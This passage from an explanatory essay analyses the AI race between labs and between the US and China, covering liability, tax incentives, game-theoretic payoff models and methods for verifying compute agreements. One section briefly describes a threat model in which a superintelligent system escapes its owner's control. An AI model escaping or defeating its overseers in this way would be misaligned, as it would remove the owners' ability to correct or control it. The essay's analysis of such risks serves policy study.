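Liability makes a company pay for more of the harm it causes, but doesn't remove the reward for being first. Gan calculates that under a perfect liability rule, which would make each lab count the whole danger its own research adds, the risk would fall from 75 to 33 per cent. If instead speed no longer affected who won the commercial prize, the risk would fall to 12 per cent. Liability is the stronger remedy in a less dangerous scenario, where racing carries a 25 per cent risk, because labs do less research when they count the whole danger than when speed doesn't affect who wins. Even there, limited liability would weaken the remedy.

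The United States has mostly asked for cooperation so far. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, the government asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Under the White House accord of September, which has no penalties, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

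Better safety work under such an accord could still reduce the risk, but Gan expects labs to use some of the added safety to go faster. If every lab raised the share of compute it uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, racing labs would raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the risk would fall only to 54 per cent.

Governments can also demand information that no competitor could get. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or testify. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

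An investigation of possible consumer protection violations shows that a government can compel a company to disclose information and can keep that information from the company's rivals, though such an investigation is not a system for controlling a race. Confidentiality matters if Armstrong and colleagues are right that teams take more risks when they know how close their competitors are.

Antitrust law can also be an obstacle to cooperation. It exists to stop rivals from jointly limiting what they sell, and an agreement to delay better models can look like such a limit. Gan notes that the companies in the September accord plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may raise antitrust concerns. American law already treats some joint research and standard-setting more leniently, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks regulators could separate agreements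 on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

Firms may want such rules for selfish reasons. As Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris, a common constraint reduces the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety to keep up. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he announced the release pause, also sets out principles for AI legislation. Proposing these is closer to the lobbying Barnett said he would expect from companies that felt trapped in a race, although one company's proposals are weak evidence about the others.

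A government could also change the price of compute. Jensen and colleagues model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of the compute spent on them. A higher price then reduces the risk of disaster only if, for the same safety spending, a 1 per cent improvement in performance worsens the odds of avoiding disaster by more than 1 per cent. If safety gets harder more slowly than that, a higher price makes disaster more likely.

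Subsidies are just as hard to get right. In the same model, a small subsidy to one developer can make the race more dangerous, while a large enough one can make a disaster as unlikely as the government likes, because the favoured company gets so far ahead that it can afford to spend heavily on safety. This assumes that the prize for winning doesn't grow with the winner's performance. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that consolidation or a cautious publicly funded developer can help in some circumstances. Both approaches concentrate a powerful technology in fewer hands, a drawback that a model of accident risk leaves out.

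### Rules that stop at the border

The main political objection to domestic rules is that they bind only domestic companies. If American developers must wait for approval or pay for the harm they might cause, Chinese developers can catch up. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel think this fear has made the usual regulatory tools largely unavailable in the United States. They estimate that AI labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe.

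They propose using the tax code instead. Companies would get a tax credit for AI safety research, and customers would get incentives to buy secure products. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety. Safety research would become profitable and capability research would stay profitable, so American firms would have no new reason to slow down and fall behind.

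Tax incentives for safety research are a good option when the obstacle is money. A company that skips a useful but expensive line of safety research may pursue it if the government covers part of the cost, and its engineers can keep improving the model in the meantime. However, the tax authority would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, and companies would have an incentive to label as much work as possible "safety".

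A credit helps much less when safety requires waiting. It doesn't reduce the reward for being first, and Gan's calculations suggest that racing labs would use some of the extra safety to speed up. To make a company indifferent to a six-month delay, the government would have to compensate it for the market it might lose. No payment to the company would make up for the six months the country would lose against its foreign rivals.

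Foreign competition also complicates sharing discoveries. Gan shows that if all labs published their capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone enforcing it. But foreign developers could read the findings too. A government worried about those developers has reason to keep research secret and regulation light. As Jensen and colleagues point out, countries may regulate too little to outcompete one another.

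## Rival states with no government above them

A national government can set one rule for every developer on its territory and punish those that break it, but no authority can do this for the United States and China. Any rules between them have to come from the two governments, and each decides whether to keep them. Being cheated can also harm a state more than a company, because a state relies on its own strength for its safety.

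### Why position matters to a state

If a company falls behind and goes bankrupt, its staff can find other jobs and the courts still protect its owners, but no higher authority protects a state that falls far behind. A state's safety depends on its strength relative to possible attackers, so it can become less safe even as its own AI improves if a rival's AI improves faster. A government may therefore refuse an agreement that would make both countries richer if it expects the rival to gain more.

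The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed a related problem, the security dilemma, in a 1978 article. One state strengthens its defences, its neighbour sees a threat and arms in response, and both end up less secure even if neither wanted a war. Abraham and colleagues note that this is especially likely when states can't tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones.

States often can't tell whether a rival's AI is meant for defensive or civilian use or for attack. A model that finds weaknesses in a country's own computer networks so engineers can repair them can also find weaknesses in another country's. A new data centre might serve hospitals or train a military system, and a rival can't tell which from its size. Rival planners will tend to prepare for the worse possibility.

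In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They expect that a state project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and they argue that verification has worked in the past under those conditions. This might be true of a separate government project, but Gan points out that a developer can use the same chips to serve customers and to train stronger models. A state that wanted superintelligence could therefore let its companies keep training them.

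### Promises nobody enforces

A state can still retaliate against a rival that cheats by giving up its own restraint, and fear of this may be enough to deter both from cheating. Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation if the game has no known end and they care enough about later rounds. If they know which round is the last, cooperation breaks down. Neither has anything to lose by cheating in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

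AI development has no fixed last round, but the arrival of AGI could end the game at any time. Abraham and colleagues model this as a repeated game. In each round, two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated pace, and then AGI either arrives or doesn't. Until it arrives, both countries earn something from the AI they already have. The countries agree to keep to the baseline, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on.

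In an invented example, accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize from AGI by 2 and brings both countries an expected harm of 1 when AGI arrives. In each round before that, a country earns 1 if both keep to the baseline and 0.5 if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it earns 1.2 and the other 0.3. The model's formula then implies that the threat of retaliation deters cheating as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the current round is below about 55 per cent. Above that, the threat fails because AGI will probably arrive before the other country can retaliate.

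A promise that holds while AGI seems far away can therefore fail once both governments expect AGI soon. Retaliation also depends on the other country noticing the acceleration, which is assumed in the model.

Dangers that build up before AGI arrives, such as misuse and proliferation, could give states another reason to hold back. Root (2026) adds these risks to a model of the race in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

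### What each outcome is worth

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan puts survival, strategic position and cost into one formula for each of the four possible outcomes. Two states each choose restraint or racing, and the formulas use these symbols:

- Y is the value a state places on surviving and prospering, apart from its strategic position.
- Z is the value of strategic control, meaning what it gains from leading its rival.
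- χ (the Greek letter chi) is the state's share of control when both restrain or both race. The two states' shares add up to 1.
- p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of catastrophe when neither state, one state or both states race.
- c is the cost of developing AI at full speed, and d is the smaller cost of pausing.

A catastrophe destroys both Y and Z, but the state bears its costs either way. In his example, Gan sets Y at 1, Z at 4 and each state's share at one half. The probabilities of catastrophe are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, racing costs 0.8, and pausing costs 0.2.

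| Outcome for one state | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both restrain | (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Breakout: it races while the rival restrains | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Race: both race | (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Waiting: it restrains while the rival races | (1 − p₁)Y − d | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival restrains itself, a state that races doubles the risk of catastrophe and spends 0.6 more on development, but it also captures the rival's half of control, for a net gain of 0.7. If the rival races, racing is worth 1.0 to the state and restraint 0.6. Both therefore race and get 1.0 each, although mutual restraint would have given each of them 2.5. Of the 1.5 each loses, 0.9 comes from the greater danger and 0.6 from the cost of development. That loss is also the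 most each would pay to monitor an agreement.

### How the value of control changes the game

Gan chose his inputs as illustrations and does not show how the game changes with Z. The figures in this part are a separate calculation that puts other numbers into his formulas. The first three rows of the table change only Z. The last row returns Z to 4 and raises p₁, the risk from a lone racer, from 0.2 to 0.4.

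| Inputs | Cooperation | Breakout | Race | Waiting | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Harmony |
| Z = 2.4 | 1.78 | 1.92 | 0.52 | 0.60 | Chicken |
| Z = 4 | 2.50 | 3.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Z = 4, p₁ = 0.4 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | Trust game |

If Z is below 2, a state does best to show restraint whatever its rival does, because control is worth too little to justify the added danger and expense of racing. If Z is above about 2.67, it does best to race whatever its rival does.

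Between those values the states are playing Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Each state would race if it expected the other to hold back. But if the other is already racing, the state would hold back, because half the prize isn't worth raising the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 40 per cent. The stable outcomes are therefore those in which one state races and the other holds back. Mutual restraint is not stable, because neither state believes the other's threat to retaliate. A government might try to look reckless so that its rival gives way.

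A more dangerous race can also cause this problem. In Gan's main scenario, a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. When he applies that scenario's risks to the example, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout.

The last row is a trust game because a lone racer now runs a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe. A breakout is worth 2.2, less than the 2.5 from cooperation, so a state that is sure its rival will cooperate has no reason to cheat. With Z at 4, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust game when the lone racer's risk passes 34 per cent.

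Even then, with these payoffs, restraint is the better choice only if a state thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to restrain. The threshold is this high because a state loses 0.6 if it wrongly trusts its rival, getting 0.4 instead of 1.0, but only 0.3 if it wrongly suspects it.

The total danger of a race therefore matters less than which racer adds it. Danger added by the first racer discourages breaking out, while danger added by the second discourages answering a breakout. If one racer brings a 40 per cent risk and two together bring 65 per cent, restraint is best whatever the rival does, even with Z at 4. In a comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author similarly argues that if the loser's AI can also cause doom, mutual restraint is the only equilibrium across a range of high risks.

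The two states may also face different incentives. Suppose the leader expects 70 per cent of control and the follower 30, with Gan's other inputs unchanged. The leader gets 3.22 from cooperation and 3.20 from a breakout, so it slightly prefers to cooperate. The follower gets 1.78 from cooperation and 3.20 from a breakout, so it prefers to break out. If it does, the leader will race too, and the follower would then do better by holding back. No pair of fixed choices is stable. An agreement that preserves the leader's advantage may suit the leader well but give the follower too little to stay in it.

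### Leaders, laggards and four worlds

Roussel and colleagues examine this inequality directly. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and four variables determine which choice is better:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in compute, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
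- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, compares the harm from a catastrophe with the benefit of winning safely. If C is 5, the catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead in capability affects the odds of winning.

A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses runs no risk from its own system. The four variables determine which of four "worlds" the two states are in. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, the states play a trust game, so it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. In Subversion, a confident leader pauses and the laggard races.

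Roussel and colleagues show these worlds on charts. The thresholds in the next table are calculated from the formulas in their appendix. The first row assumes equal rivals, a winner who takes everything and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), and each later row changes one of these assumptions.

| Situation | Preemption | Middle range | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: Trust | C above 8.9 |
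| A clear leader (Δ = 0.2) | C below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: Subversion | C above 3.6 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2: Trust | C above 2.2 |
| A smaller prize (W = 0.7) | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9: Trust | C above 5.9 |

Two equally matched states will both pause without any assurance only if they fear catastrophe very strongly, because a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time. Doubling the uncertainty reduces that to 68 per cent, so each state gains less from cutting corners and needs less fear of catastrophe to pause.

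In the second row, the clear leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both sides pause. The laggard can raise its own chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing alone. It does so if it thinks a catastrophe would be only two or three times as bad as a safe win is good, while the leader still prefers to pause. If C rises above 3.6, the laggard prefers to pause too. A moratorium can therefore be easier to reach when the gap is wide than when the rivals are equal, provided the laggard fears a catastrophe enough.

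The 15 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those answers concern advanced AI in general, not the difference between racing and pausing, yet the model assigns the whole risk to racing. It also assumes that after a mutual pause, one of the two states still wins and does so in complete safety. If careful development remained somewhat dangerous, pausing would reduce the risk by less than the model predicts.

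Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see C as higher. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed that year at Bletchley Park in England, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence of concern, but a government can set up an institute to test AI without slowing AI development. It doesn't show that either Washington or Beijing has reached the threshold at which it would pause. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration, while pursuing "global AI dominance", has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned, meaning that it would act as people intend.

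### What rivals know about each other

Models differ on whether states would take more or fewer risks if they knew how far ahead or behind they were. Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge generally makes teams take more risks. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), a later paper by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, found the opposite for all but the fiercest races. It compares states' safety choices under different assumptions about what they know of each other's capabilities.

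Both results can be right, depending on what the states learn. A state that has overestimated its rival can relax once it has accurate information. But if two states learn that they are almost level and that a small lead decides the race, each can see that it could win by being a little less safe.

Roussel and colleagues side with the older result. They expect that more uncertainty about the capability gap would make a moratorium stable in more cases, though they have not yet tested this in their model. The disagreement matters for agreements that require states to publish test results. Such a rule could ease a race with moderate stakes but intensify one in which both sides think the next few months will decide the outcome.

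Accurate information may be hard to get in any case. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that existing measurements are imprecise. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other has broken into its systems. Each side could then expect to win a war against the other.

Knowing a rival's strength is also different from knowing whether it is keeping a promise. A state could assure others that it is keeping its promise, as a trust game requires, without revealing its exact capabilities. Rivals might learn a great deal about a state's strength from public test scores and still not know whether it has a hidden project.

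### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game?

People who think an agreement is hopeless usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any government worried enough about AI to want a safety treaty would also understand the military and economic stakes. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he warned that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He thought arms control would be unstable, at least in the early period around superintelligence, because breaking out of an agreement would be too easy and too tempting.

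The same essay quotes another sceptic, Hunter Ash, on why nuclear deterrence is a poor model. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and its rival can keep its own in reserve to retaliate. If safety advocates are right about AGI, building it and "firing" it are the same act. A state that has kept its promise not to build AGI would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50 per cent.

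The essay's reply rests on the much lower thresholds described earlier, which apply when doom is far worse than winning is good. It adds that whether breaking a mutual pause is worthwhile does not depend on how bad losing would be. A state that trusts its rival to pause compares the pause with the gamble of building superintelligence alone. Fear of losing matters only if the state doubts that its rival is pausing. Verification can address that doubt, but it does much less about the desire to win.

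This distinction is useful because arguments for racing often fail to separate the two motives. If American officials want superintelligence first only because they fear that China will get it, they are in a trust game. If they would want it first even if China were certain to hold back, they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a game of Chicken. The essay also allows for a case in which the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing and the risk of doom is very low. Both sides then prefer a race to a pause, so they have no agreement to seek.

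In arguing that states face a trust game, Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of those who want to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. They derive three dangers from these assumptions.

The first danger is war, because a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to attack before the rival finishes, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid an attack. The other state might not realise what is at stake, might not know about the project, or might believe that it can still win. The first possibility contradicts the assumption that states are well informed, and the second is unlikely for a project of this size. The third means that the race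 is close, so the leader can't count on winning.

The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped. A sudden leap in capability makes a decisive advantage possible, but in theory control is also hardest to keep during such a leap. The third danger is that a government with such a system could use it against its own citizens and end the democracy the system was meant to protect.

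In Gan's formulas, a likely preventive war would increase p₁, the danger a lone racer faces, and could produce a trust game even if AI itself were easy to control. But preventive war is far from certain. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, and they expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They add that a state might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis, if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

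Katzke and Futerman show how bad loss of control would be, but take no position on how likely it is. A government that put the chance at 2 per cent could accept everything they say about the damage and still race. The threat to democracy may weigh even less in the decision, because the officials who choose to race might expect to hold the new power themselves.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that danger alone will stop a race. In its model, players choose when to deploy AGI. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe but gives a rival time to win, and when the winner takes almost everything, the risk of losing the race can outweigh the gain in safety. In this "suicide region", both players deploy early even though they expect a net loss once they account for the risk of catastrophe. Each deploys too soon even if it fully counts its own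 ruin, because it ignores the other's.

Neither side can prove that its game fits all states at all times. The case for a trust game is strongest if states mainly want to survive, as Katzke and Futerman assume, and weakest if a government wants to dominate its rival.

### Would winning be decisive?

How much control is worth depends largely on whether the first state to build AGI could dominate the others. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this in *Against racing to AGI*. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A state at level 30 might easily defeat a rival at level 15, but it doesn't follow that it could defeat one at level 29. A decisive advantage may require a large lead, and they give several reasons why a large lead would be hard to build and keep:

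- Military strength depends partly on having many weapons, such as drones. Better AI doesn't produce them overnight, especially while progress in robotics is slow.
- If extra compute and data bring smaller and smaller improvements, the leader has to work harder for each advance than the follower does to catch up. The follower can also train its own system on the leader's outputs.
- Spies can steal a finished model. On a five-level scale of security, where the top level can withstand the most capable states, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3.
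- A rival facing defeat could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

The main objection is that AI might start to improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes a huge one within months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid improvement would also make the leading state more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case it would not dominate anyone. This reduces the expected value of winning, but a government confident in its engineers might still try to win.

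Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to domination. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence. According to Rendall and colleagues, James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even by a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues respond that states that feared a disarming strike, even wrongly, might be quicker to use their weapons in a crisis.

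Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple set of payoffs to show the effect of their arguments. They start with the payoffs assumed by those who want to race, in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint against a racing rival. They reduce the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because racing remains the better choice whatever the rival does. They then reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not be decisive. A state whose rival restrains itself now gets 3 whether it races or not.

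A tie is weak support for a treaty, because the slightest increase in the prize would bring back the temptation to cheat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their numbers matters, but the tie is part of that order. Their case would be stronger if they also subtracted the risk of catastrophe from the payoff for racing alone, since a lone racer can lose control of its AI too. Mutual restraint would then be strictly better than racing alone.

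Gan's formulas indicate how much depends on whether the advantage is decisive. With Z at 4, breaking out stops being worthwhile when a lone racer's risk exceeds 34 per cent. If a decisive advantage doubled Z to 8, the risk would have to exceed 43 per cent. The threshold never passes 55 per cent, however large Z becomes, because a state that cooperates already has half of the control and a 90 per cent chance of surviving. This calculation again changes only the stated inputs. It suggests that doubts about decisive advantage matter most when the danger is moderate, since even a very large prize might not justify building superintelligence alone if catastrophe were more likely than not, while a modest prize could be enough if the danger were small.

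It is also unclear whether both countries are now racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has loosened limits on advanced chip sales to China. They find little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. China could be hiding such an effort, but they think the idea of a race comes largely from American companies and officials, some of whom benefit from it.

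In a trust game, a mistaken belief about whether the rival will hold back can be enough to start the race. With the payoffs calculated earlier, an American government that saw a 60 per cent chance of Chinese restraint would have an expected payoff of 1.72 from racing and 1.66 from holding back, so it would race. China would then do better to race as well, even if it had been willing to hold back.

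## Checking a rival's compliance, and why states resist inspection

The owner of a data centre can read its logs to find out what its machines did, but a foreign inspector can't trust those logs, because the host may have falsified them or moved the forbidden work to an undeclared site. Verification, the process of checking whether another party is complying, therefore has to work even if the host is cheating. It also has to be acceptable to an honest host, which has secrets to protect.

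Domestic reporting rules don't solve the problem of checking a rival's compliance. The European Union, the United States and China all have laws or initiatives under which developers report what their systems can do, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that such reports don't replace outside oversight. The reports are even less useful between rivals, because the government collecting them may itself be cheating.

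### From counting chips to judging their work

Inspectors would probably start with chips, which are physical objects made in a small number of factories. Developers also need data and algorithms, but they can copy those onto a drive and hide them.

An inspector needs to know how many chips a country has. Suppose production and trade records show that it has acquired 5 million, and inspectors find 4.9 million of them at declared sites. If the records are right, at most 100,000 chips could be in use for forbidden work. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, see this as an advantage of regulating AI through chips, because the more chips inspectors account for, the less can be going on elsewhere. But 100,000 chips made up one of the world's largest training clusters in 2024, so even a 2 per cent gap could hide a serious project. Smuggling or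 secret production would widen the gap, as would gaming chips, the best of which are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. The largest data centres draw as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres. Some, such as satellite surveillance, need little or no help from the country under suspicion. Others need either its permission, as site visits do, or special rules about the chips. Small sites are harder to spot, and they matter if developers can split a training run among many of them. A state also cannot easily show that it has no secret site. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparable way to prove that it lacks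 one.

Even an inspector who has found every chip doesn't know whether the chips are serving customers or training a stronger model. Hacking into a data centre is unlikely to give a reliable view of everything it runs. The host therefore has to help. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a proposal from 2026, would work roughly like this:

1. Devices attached to the network cables record the data that passes through them.
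2. The system computes a short code from each record and gives the code to the inspector. The code doesn't reveal the record, but if the host later changes the record, the two will no longer match. Cryptographers call such a code a commitment.
3. The inspector picks some of the records at random.
4. The host produces those records in a computer facility with no connection to the outside world. Machines there check that the records match their commitments and that the work followed the rules.
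5. Only the verdict leaves the facility.

Random sampling reduces the number of records inspectors have to check. If 1 per cent of the records came from forbidden work, a sample of 500 would include at least one such record 99 per cent of the time. If only one record in 10,000 did, the same sample would miss them all 95 per cent of the time. A training run large enough to matter would probably leave far more traces than that, but only if it ran on monitored chips.

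Finally, inspectors have to judge whether the work is permitted under the rule the states have chosen. Ideally, states might allow a dangerous project only after an international body had approved the developer's case that it was safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a cap on training compute as a stand-in, because the science of AI safety is too immature to support the better rule. Inspectors can measure compute, but better algorithms let a developer do more with the same amount, so a fixed cap becomes less protective over time.

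A rule that chips may only run approved models might be easier to check. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, contrasts this with checking that a training run stays within agreed limits, which is technically harder but would allow some training to continue. Lui cautions against putting most of the technical and political effort into the easier approach. Amodo, which builds verification tools, explains in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that some tools can check several rules and others only one, so it needs governments and developers to say which claims matter most.

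### What the Oxford study found

The study by Harack and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025, is one of the fullest assessments of whether states could check an AI agreement. It deliberately makes the job hard by assuming that:

- developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency;
- algorithms improve quickly, so a given amount of compute becomes much more powerful;
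- armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work; and
- a treaty may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

A method that works under these assumptions should also work if the real problem is easier. Harack and colleagues apply the assumptions to five families of agreement. The table gives their verdict on each for 2025 and for a future in which states have prepared seriously for five years.

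| Family | Example | Checkable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing what is known about AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources | A joint international project | Yes | Yes |
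| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting dangerous computations and responding to them | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for work done in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

This table shows that states could check many agreements without speculative new technology, and within a few years they could check rules for data centres too. Weapons are much harder to check, because they move around and no army wants a rival examining its software. States can improve their options by starting early, for instance by tracking chips and keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment.

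Most of the agreements in the table that are easiest to check don't restrain anyone. For example, two countries can run a joint research project in full view of each other and still race to develop AI at home. The agreements that would slow a race are in the "regulate" family, and according to the study, states couldn't yet check compliance with those.

The missing tools would take longer to put in place if engineers built them into the AI chips. A device outside the chip, such as a recorder on a network cable, might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. It doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so both countries could watch an older factory make it. A new feature inside the chip would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chip and then replace much of the existing stock. Either way, the states would have to start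 serious work at least one year, and perhaps several, before full-scale checking began.

The cost is less certain. Harack and colleagues say many questions remain about how much it would cost to put recorders on networks at scale. They also list non-financial drawbacks, such as lost secrecy, a delay before an agreement takes effect and slower computing. Their estimates are expert judgements about systems that nobody has yet run across a whole country, and they depend on governments wanting the systems to work.

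David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, reviewed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* and concluded on 1 December 2026 that the tools were still not ready. The study's estimate of "a few years" is therefore better read as starting when governments begin serious work than as starting in July 2025.

### Three approaches to US-Chinese verification

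Chinese and Western researchers have also worked on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that the two countries could check. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

The form of oversight states could start soonest relies on people, such as auditors, inspectors and whistleblowers, since states already know how to train auditors. Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the main AI companies instead of waiting for futuristic technology. Harack and colleagues agree that states could set up such schemes fairly quickly, but doubt that an agreement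 could rely on people alone, because they may be unreliable and may leak secrets.

Proof depends on mathematics and cryptography. Some leading AI chips already offer confidential computing, which hides data from a machine's operator during processing and lets the machine show outsiders which program it ran. Harack and colleagues think this could let verification start quickly on part of the world's compute. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, are further from use on large AI systems. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* keeps them as a second option in case they mature.

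Infrastructure means equipment in or around the data centre, such as network recorders and power monitors. Many of the parts are ordinary technology, but a complete system that two hostile governments would trust is still at the research stage. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a model or its machines, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The field is active but could not yet equip an international inspectorate.

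The approaches can make up for one another's weaknesses. Proof that one data centre followed the rules doesn't reveal an undeclared second one, but an employee who has worked there might report it. A recorder can track billions of computations, which are too many for an auditor to follow.

### What states could check now

The candidate agreements described earlier range from a hotline to a full pause. By these assessments, the two countries could check compliance with some parts of each agreement in late 2026, but not others.

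| Agreement | What they could check now | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Whether the other side answers, and what it chooses to share | Whether it reports every serious accident |
| Shared testing practice | Test results for a model that both sides can use | Whether the host has a stronger model that it didn't test |
| Limits on uses such as weapons | Very little | What the software in a weapon can do |
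| Limits on training | Construction and power use at large sites | How much compute goes into each training run |
| Full pause | Whether known data centres have shut down | Whether a data centre that stays open only serves customers |

The strongest agreement on the list is in one way easier to check than the one before it, because satellites and inspectors can tell whether a large data centre is switched off but not whether it is training a model slightly larger than the rules allow. For this reason, David (in Somerville) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that the new tools would then let them reopen.

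Shutting data centres would be very expensive, because it would cut off customers as well as researchers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement that would avoid this cost, in which a coalition led by the United States and China stops dangerous advances but keeps today's safe applications running. Inspectors would therefore have to tell permitted computation from prohibited computation. Better tools for this would mainly make a pause cheap enough for governments to consider, since shutting data centres could already achieve one.

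This helps explain why the industry petition of July 2026 asked the US government to support international work on the tools a slowdown would need. Choussat and Khoja report that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the same message, which is closer to lobbying by the companies themselves than the petition alone is.

### Why arms control is rare

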